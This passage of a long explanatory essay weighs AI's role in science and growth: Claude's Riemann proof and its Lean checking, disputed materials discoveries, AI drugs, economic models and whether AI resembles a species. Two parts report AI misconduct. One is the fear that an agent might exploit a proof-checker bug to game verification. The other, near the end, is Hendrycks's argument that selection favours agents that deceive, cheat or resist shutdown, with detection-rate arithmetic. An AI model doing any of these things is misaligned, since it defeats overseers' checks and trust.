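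According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the arithmetic then puts an upper limit on certain sums over primes. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push those sums above the limit, so there can't be one. Zeros come in pairs mirrored across the line, so a zero to the left, with real part 0.4 for example, would need a partner to the right, with real part 0.6, which has already been ruled out.

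Alpöge writes in his note that he had been combining two ideas in a toy version of the problem, and then guided Claude to the real setting that resembled it. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example concerns theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The proof uses a long chain of them, and Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge writes that Claude made tens of such contributions.

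He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His description of them relies on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". His account is candid and reduces his share of the credit. It also suits his employer, which was about to make its stock-market debut. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce the result at such a time.

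In August, a non-mathematician's encouragement had produced a better bound but no proof. The comparison suggests that an expert's sense of direction still mattered a great deal, though other things had changed too. The announcement did not identify the version of Claude, which may have been stronger than the August one. Alpöge could also build on a published idea that Sumner did not have, a result on Stepanov determinants that OpenAI announced on 6 October. His timeline starts with that result and reaches the generalised hypothesis 41 days later.

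### How people checked 17 million lines

Hindustan Times expected the checking to take weeks, but volunteers did most of it in a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certificate. It covers four points:

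1. **The statement means what it should.** Alpöge's theorem uses the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on the project that produced it, so nobody wrote the definition to suit this proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
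3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend on only the three standard axioms. One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code to run his checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, so Claude was not marking its own work. Many other people ran the checkers too.

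A better reason for doubt was that Lean's kernel might contain a bug. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people feared that an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless wrote con-leche, a checker that has been proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. It was ready just in time for Alpöge's proof.

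The evidence that the proof is correct is therefore stronger than the evidence for most theorems in journals. The Clay Institute's rules still require publication and a two-year wait, but these have little to do with whether the hypothesis is true.

### Why nobody understands the whole proof

A proof can pass Lean's checks without being short or clear. The original code was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of its files had any comments. Volunteers found that the final argument took up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest built tools that the argument needed, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

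Alpöge made matters worse by writing, as a joke, that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language, and newspapers repeated the number. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted the joke and apologised on 23 November. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still far too long to read.

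On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions of the proof, which they had made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Deleting unused code would have saved only about 8 percent, so Sernau had to change the argument itself. He expanded the definitions until the proof was one long chain, simplified the chain, and condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. An ordinary computer can build the short version in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

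But Claude wrote all the code in the new versions and, according to their notes, no mathematician has read them through. Rubinstein has checked the short one by computer and is writing an explanation with help from three AI models. A 265-page draft dated 22 November still lacked readable proofs of several steps. Root.cz mentions two longer explanations, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which also relied heavily on AI and have not had a full independent review.

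Some mathematicians were angry about the way Alpöge released the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions from the press. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Their complaint is fair as a matter of professional manners, but waiting would have delayed the work of other people, who shortened the proof and began explaining it within days.

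Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been writing his own proof without AI, released an unfinished 940-page draft within hours of Alpöge's note. He says it has many problems. If he can repair them, mathematicians will be able to compare a human proof of the hypothesis with one that an AI largely found.

### Enzymes and new materials

Laboratory scientists have no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), how much of the work was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

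The group's objection is about credit, and the enzyme system could be real whoever found it first. But the objection matters a good deal when judging what AI can discover, because a model that receives a group's unpublished findings and then describes the same system may have done little more than explain them well. Anthropic and the group could settle much of the dispute by publishing dated records of what Claude received and what it added.

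Two projects from 2023 show how hard it can be even to tell whether a discovery is new. Google DeepMind's GNoME used neural networks to predict 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them supposedly stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if it does not tend to break down into other compounds, which researchers can estimate by calculating its energy.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024. They found many variations on known materials, and thousands of compounds containing radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They saw little evidence that any of the predictions were at once new, believable and useful. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Their work is good evidence that many of the predictions are accurate, but it doesn't show that GNoME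 is useful for finding materials, because the laboratories made these without its help.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, went further and made its materials. Software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The researchers reported about 40 new compounds after 17 days. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop checked each result and concluded in a 2024 paper that none of the compounds was new.

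Their main explanation is that the predicted crystals had each element in its own fixed positions, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions at random. About two thirds of the A-Lab's "new" compounds were probably known materials of this disordered kind, which the software had misidentified as the predicted ordered ones. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

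Both sides have a point. The robots made materials without human help, which was difficult. But the loop's test was too weak to distinguish a discovery from a mistake, so running it for another year would mainly have added doubtful compounds to the list.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has the best clinical evidence of any drug that AI clearly helped to design. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico's software proposed targeting the protein TNIK, and other software generated the molecule.

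In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

The difference is encouraging because patients with this disease normally get worse. However, the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the margins of error overlapped. The trial was mainly designed to test safety, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. A much larger trial would be needed to establish that the drug works.

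Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug owned by Takeda, has gone further. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had beaten a placebo in two large late-stage trials. Some people call it the first AI-designed drug to get this far, but the software behind it mostly used physics to calculate how tightly a molecule would bind to its target. The trial results are good evidence that computers can help design a drug that works, but much weaker evidence that the language models and other neural networks behind the current excitement about AI can do so.

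### Solving problems, choosing them and understanding the answers

Claude had a precisely stated problem in the Riemann hypothesis, but the A-Lab's researchers could not give their system one. "Find a new and useful material" doesn't specify what counts as new or what the material would be useful for, and this ambiguity caused the system's mistakes. The contrast supports Hassabis's condition that a suitable problem has a clear objective.

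There is much less evidence that AI can choose good problems. The August result is a partial exception, because Sumner asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis and it instead produced a better bound on the zeros. But mathematicians had been raising that bound for decades, so Claude did not have to work out that raising it further would interest them. Rentosertib is another partial exception, because software chose which protein to target, though people chose the disease.

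Mathematicians disagree about how much an answer is worth without an explanation. Tao said of the Riemann proof, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", and compared the method to strip-mining. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* pairs his remark with a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who thought mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics. By Thurston's standard, most of the proof's value is still to come.

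A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee the answer only if the hypothesis held. That guarantee is now unconditional, although mathematicians have had another fast, guaranteed test since 2002. Similarly, a drug can help patients before anyone knows exactly how it works.

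A lack of human understanding may not stop further discoveries either. On 29 November Axiom Math, which develops AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. The code compiles, but it assumes three results from the literature, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems. If they do, Axiom will have built on the proof before any mathematician had read it in full.

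## Whether faster discovery would transform society

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably have little immediate effect outside mathematics. A discovery usually changes people's lives only after someone turns it into a product or treatment and many others use it. Whether AI will change civilisation as much as any earlier transition did therefore depends on hospitals, factories and governments as well as on AI.

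Hassabis predicted that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Taken literally, this means change at a hundred times the rate. Economic historians usually estimate that British income per person grew by well under 1 percent a year in the early decades of that revolution. A hundred times half a percent is 50 percent a year, which no large economy has ever sustained. Hassabis was probably speaking loosely, but others have argued for something similar in more detail.

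### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Forethought, their research organisation, considers a century of progress in a decade likely even on conservative assumptions. They start from an estimate that the cognitive work AI models can do grows more than twentyfold each year, while the number of human researchers grows by only a few percent.

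Suppose AI now does a thousandth as much useful research as people do. If that amount grows twentyfold each year, AI will do 2 percent as much as people after one year, 40 percent after two, and eight times as much after three. Progress would speed up by less than the increase in research effort if λ, the return to extra effort in the growth model for AI research, is below 1. If λ were 0.5, making progress ten times as fast would take a hundred times the effort. At twentyfold annual growth, AI would supply that effort before the end of the fourth year.

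MacAskill and Moorhouse also claim that their conclusion holds without recursive self-improvement, even if compute soon stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly. Thinking that r is below 1, so that self-improvement would slow down, is therefore not enough to reject their conclusion. The better objection is that AI may not be able to substitute for human researchers, which their conclusion requires. Twentyfold growth won't help much if AI remains bad at part of the job, such as choosing problems. More thinking also doesn't make an experiment on mice finish sooner.

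Rapid progress might not be good. It could bring new weapons of mass destruction or AI-enabled autocracies, which could force governments to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and the other is that it would add very little. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, and compares the problem to an air force that hires more pilots when it has run out of planes. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

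- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a powerful AI could do only slightly better.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and fears can hold back a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
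- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. He thinks AI will find ways around many of them over time, such as tests on cells that can replace tests on animals.

His main prediction is that powerful AI would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists could have made many of them years earlier. And most don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.

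These reasons are weaker than they look. Scientists who have made one great discovery get more money and better students, which helps them make another. Amodei's example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which took about 25 years to be repurposed for gene editing. But the biologists who found the repeated DNA in 1987 didn't know what it was for. Others showed that it was part of a bacterial immune system only in 2007, after many more genomes had been sequenced, and gene editing followed five years later. Much of the delay came from missing data, which Amodei himself lists as a limit.

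Amodei has a better answer on clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. But researchers could also test them quickly because many people were catching the disease. A drug that slows ageing could take decades to test in the same way. Amodei accepts this, and hopes that biological markers would reveal the drug's effect sooner.

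Amdahl's law applies to medicine as well as to AI research. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop. AI makes nine years of the work 100 times faster, but the last year, in which doctors follow patients, stays the same. The nine years shrink to 33 days, so development takes about 1.09 years, which is about 9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, development would be only 10 times faster. Running many projects at once would produce more treatments, but each would still take at least a year.

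Amodei's more specific forecasts include cutting cancer deaths by 95 percent or more and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. As he partly acknowledges, that trend is a poor guide because much of the rise came from saving children. Saving a child from an infection may add 70 years of life, far more than an 80-year-old usually gains by surviving cancer.

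He is less confident about poverty and politics. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20 percent a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within a decade. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy.

Critics disagree with the essay from both sides. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) expects slower progress because human failings and legal limits constrain it more than Amodei thinks. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that he gives no good reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans. Neither side can test the forecast yet, because his 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI exists. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he thought it might arrive within one to two years, so even on his fastest timetable the results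 would not be due until the 2030s.

### How replacing workers could raise growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Investment in machines alone has diminishing returns because machines need people to work with them. A second computer, for example, helps a worker less than the first. AI that could do all human work would remove this limit, because companies could then build workers as well as machines.

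If machines did everything, output would grow as fast as the stock of machines:

growth rate = s × (Y/K) − δ

- s is the share of output that people invest in new machines.
- Y/K is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines.
- δ (delta) is the share of machines that wears out each year.

With ordinary values for a modern economy (a saving rate, s, of 20 percent, an output-capital ratio, Y/K, of 0.4 and a depreciation rate, δ, of 5 percent), full automation alone produces growth of only 3 percent. If machines also become twice as productive, growth rises to 11 percent, and if they become four times as productive, it rises to 27 percent. Growth keeps rising as long as the machines keep improving.

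Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a computer model of the transition to an economy automated by AI. In the model, investment buys compute and research, more compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. During the period of automation, the model predicts annual economic growth of 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised at how little automation rapid growth required. With GATE's default settings, growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. They then added three obstacles: AI companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. Even with these obstacles, growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent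 of tasks.

But the default settings also give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that real investment is too low, but it is more likely that the model leaves out too many obstacles. It assumes that software can replace any worker, with no need for robots, and *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains that a single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions for everyone's benefit. GATE is useful for showing how the feedback could work, but its growth rates are not credible forecasts.

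### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones thinks growth could accelerate, but slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculations the computer should do. He calls tasks like this, which hold the rest back, "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the idea draws on the 1986 explosion of the *Challenger* space shuttle, when the failure of rubber seals in the cold was enough to destroy it, however well its other parts worked.

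Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, whereas earlier it was between researchers and compute. At σ = 0, infinite productivity at some tasks adds nothing, and the gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

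| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of the economy) | Gain from infinite cognitive labour (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.6. That difference alone more than quadruples the gain from automating cognitive labour.

The low figures are also based on the replaced workers staying idle, since the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If those workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 78 percent instead of 19. The actual gain would probably fall somewhere between, because an accountant, for example, would need time to retrain as an electrician.

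Jones and Tonetti then simulated a future in which AI automates research as well as production. They based one scenario on the whole US private business sector and another on the computer industry, where machines have improved unusually fast.

| | If AI continues past trends | If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
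| Result | income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity at the other 95 percent would make output only about 3.6 times as large, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people's own productivity improves, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

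These numbers rest on shaky measurements. To estimate how quickly automation had spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share machines did in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". ChatGPT's figures imply that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation actually spread half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

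The main disagreement is over how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, machines take over about 1.7 percent of them in the first year, and in the fast scenario about 4 percent. Taking over half of the remaining tasks in five years would require a rate of about 13 percent a year. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

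*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the wider dispute largely to the importance that economists give to weak links. But economists also disagree with each other. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7. Even at the higher rate, AI would add only about 7 percent to output in ten years, so Aghion and Bunel's estimate is much closer to Acemoglu's than to GATE's.

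Jones's argument is more convincing for the next few years, because his model explains why growth stayed at 2 percent through 150 years of remarkable inventions. For the longer term, his own fast scenario shows that weak links delay explosive growth but don't necessarily prevent it.

Much can also change while growth stays slow. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income by almost 20 in 150 years, and it held steady at that rate while electric light, antibiotics and aeroplanes arrived. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, also captures little about health. If AI cured most cancers, GDP might hardly change, but few people would call the effect modest. Conversable Economist suggests that such gains could matter more for human wellbeing than faster growth, so Amodei could be right about medicine even if Jones is right about the economy.

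Weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive before its benefits. Jones points out that a company needs every part of a process to work, while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it could run a factory.

### Invention, products and adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They object to utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

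Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, separates the stages that a technology goes through:

- Invention produces a new method or capability, such as a language model.
- Innovation turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
- Early adoption begins when people use the product, for example to make simple apps.
- Adaptation happens when people change what they do because of it. His example is software that people tailor to each individual.

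These stages move at different speeds, so a company can release a much better model every few months while a hospital takes years to change how it keeps records. Electric power followed this pattern. Many factories first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout, which gained them little. The larger gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

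Narayanan also warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. This is a good reason not to infer an economic transformation from a benchmark score or a mathematical proof.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. A much better objection is that AI could do the work of adoption itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Amodei's powerful AI would use the same keyboard, email and video calls as a remote employee, so a company could give it a job without rebuilding anything. It could also write its own connections to old software and train the staff. Discovery also needs few adopters. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis before most companies had used AI for anything,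 and a small group could likewise design a weapon while institutions such as hospitals were still updating their records.

This reply is strong on discovery and harm but weaker on the rest of the economy, because companies have to decide how much access to give an AI and who is responsible for its mistakes, as they would with even a very capable new employee. The break-in at Hugging Face gave them a good reason to be cautious with AI agents. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, made a similar point about society as a whole in a post quoted by Axios, writing that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing".

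### The evidence from 2026

AI adoption is growing steadily but not explosively. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) discuss US Census figures on the share of firms that use AI. On the same survey question, that share rose from about 18 to 22 percent in eight months. It would reach half of firms in a little under five years if it kept rising by the same number of points, or in less than three if it kept growing by the same proportion. Eight months of data is too little to distinguish these paths. The share also shows little about how extensively firms use AI, since a firm that drafts a few letters with it counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

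Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). If both figures described the same developers, they would fit a weak-link process in which coding was a little over a third of the work and the rest took as long as before.

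The missing downloads suggest that people's time to try new software is another limit. However, download counts don't include programs that companies write for their own use, which cheap coding makes much more attractive. The study is good evidence against treating lines of code as output, but it probably misses some of the benefit.

There is a similar gap between the use of AI and its effect on profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Profits are a poor measure of what society gains, however. If every haulage firm uses AI to cut its costs by the same amount, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the benefit and profits return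 to their earlier level.

All three findings are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they don't refute the forecasts of Amodei or of MacAskill and Moorhouse, which concern AI that can replace researchers and work for weeks alone. Most of the companies in these surveys were using systems that needed regular supervision, so their results provide little evidence about what AI that can replace researchers would do.

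Early figures would be a poor guide even if the technology were the same, because Amdahl's law implies that most of the gain from automation comes at the end. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether all tasks are eventually automated or humans keep 3 percent of them. After that, growth explodes under full automation but falls to a very low rate if humans keep the 3 percent.

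The data can still count against forecasts that give dates. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which then keeps rising. The US economy grew faster than that in 2021, as it recovered from the pandemic, but growth fell back to between 2.5 and 3 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. If growth does break with the past, it will therefore do so later than the scenario assumes. GATE's forecast of 23 percent for 2027 can soon be checked in the same way. For forecasts without a date, the most useful figures would be how long the slow parts of each process take, such as the time from finished code to a release, or from a promising molecule to an approved drug. If those times fell sharply, the weak links would be less of a constraint, and companies could measure the change years before it showed up in GDP.

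## Whether AI resembles a new species

AI could transform the economy and still be a tool, as electricity was. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks the word "tool" is too weak. In a TED talk, Suleyman (2024) said his six-year-old nephew had asked him what an AI was. He answered that it was a clever piece of software that had read most of the text on the open internet, and was stumped when the boy asked if that made it like a person.

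He objected to calling AI a "tool" because people control a tool completely, whereas AI is harder to predict and can act by itself if people let it. He proposed "something like a new digital species" instead. The phrase drew attention to models' existing ability to converse, remember, reason to some extent and make rough plans. He also thought a more honest metaphor would help people "contain this wave" by deciding which limits to set.

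Suleyman called the species metaphor "just an analogy" and ended by saying that in one sense AI "isn't a new species at all", because it distils what people have created. When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, pointed out that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds, Suleyman called this a weakness of the framing. He thought models would replicate themselves only if engineers designed them to, and that engineers should not do this.

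This is an odd concession, because reproduction is one of the first things a biologist would look for. Mosses and bacteria form species although they have no language, personality or plans. The abilities Suleyman lists therefore give hardly any reason to compare AI to a species, though they do give reasons to compare it to a person.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, used nearly the same words to warn about AI in September 2026. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he fears that if companies learn to control superintelligence, they will have made "a new artificial species" that obeys a tiny handful of people. His concern here was the species' obedience, whereas many people assume that a new species would have purposes of its own.

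### What biologists mean by a species

Biologists use several definitions, because no single one suits every form of life:

- **Biological.** A species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Ernst Mayr made this definition standard in the 1940s. It doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing.
- **Phylogenetic.** A species is the smallest group with a common ancestor that biologists can tell apart from other groups.
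- **Ecological.** A species is a line of descent with its own niche, meaning its own way of living off its surroundings.

Programmers can merge two AI models, much as mating combines two genomes, by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This often works if both models descend from the same base model. It usually fails otherwise, because weights in the same position serve different functions in separately trained networks. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies population genetics to generations of models. If merging counts as interbreeding, the descendants of one open model might count as a species by Mayr's definition, while Claude and GPT would belong to different ones.

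The phylogenetic definition of a species fits AI best. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among two million models on Hugging Face and found that relatives resemble each other. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that over 60 percent of the models there lacked information about their ancestry. But the distance between two models' weights tends to match their distance on the family tree, so researchers can reconstruct the tree from the weights, much as biologists do from DNA. Scholars also reconstruct family trees of medieval manuscripts, using the mistakes that each copyist passed on. A family tree therefore shows only that something was copied with changes, whether or not it is alive.

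In *Pan-Evo*, the biologist William Sherwin (2024) treats living and non-living information as parts of one evolutionary process, which can produce separate "species". He thinks AI might do little harm to biological life if both behave intelligently, because they do best in very different environments. For now, though, AI runs in data centres that people build, pay for and keep running because it is useful to them, so its niche is more like a farm animal's than a wild competitor's.

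AI as a whole is not a single species under any of these definitions. Butler's proposal of a new kingdom was closer, since a kingdom can contain many species that have little in common.

### What would count as natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI will meet all three. He later led the work that defined AGI by ten human abilities.

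| Condition | In animals | In AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals differ | Models differ in their weights, instructions and harnesses |
| Heredity | Offspring resemble their parents | Adapted copies keep most of the original's weights, and new models reuse old data and methods |
| Differential reproduction | Some individuals leave more offspring | People copy, run and build on some models more than others |

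In the last row, developers' choices take the place of reproduction. Rabbits produce their own offspring, but a model has descendants because a company pays for a successor, a programmer adapts a downloaded copy, or customers want more copies running. Heredity also differs, since a company can copy one idea from a rival and design the rest of its next model from scratch, whereas a rabbit gets nearly all its genes from two parents. Laufer and his colleagues found that two models adapted from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random mutation wouldn't normally produce this pattern, but programmers changing a model for similar reasons would.

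Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. If copies resemble their originals exactly, it reduces to

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The equation has no term for who or what does the selecting, so it applies to selective breeding, which produced poodles, as well as to natural selection, which produced wolves.

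### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

The argument in Hendrycks runs as follows:

1. Competition pushes companies and armed forces to give AI agents more work and less supervision.
2. Agents with weaker constraints have more options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a law-abiding agent can, and more.
3. People copy the agents that get the best results. They are also more likely to keep an agent that is hard to switch off.
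4. Over many generations, deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power therefore spread. A generation of AI might last only minutes.

Careful developers can't prevent this by themselves, because agents from less careful ones would outcompete theirs.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not it is intended. He says an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. A combine harvester would also meet this definition, so part of his conclusion is much less alarming than it sounds, but the part about agents that deceive people or resist being switched off is alarming.

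Whether such traits spread depends on how often people notice them. Suppose 1 percent of a company's agents cheat in ways that improve their results, and in each generation customers make 10 percent more copies of a cheating agent than of an honest one. The ratio of cheating to honest agents then grows by 10 percent per generation, and cheating agents are in the majority after 49 generations. This takes about half a century at one generation a year, or seven weeks at one a day.

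Now suppose the company also tests its agents and discards the cheats it catches in each generation. A small difference in the detection rate can then determine whether cheats spread or disappear. If the company catches one in twenty, the ratio still grows, by a factor of 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 per generation. If it catches one in ten, the factor is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the cheats slowly disappear.

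### Domestic and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also hold when people selectively breed animals, but Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness is based on undirected selection. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet breeders have made many breeds meek, partly by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated in this sense, because people decide which models to build, release and retire.

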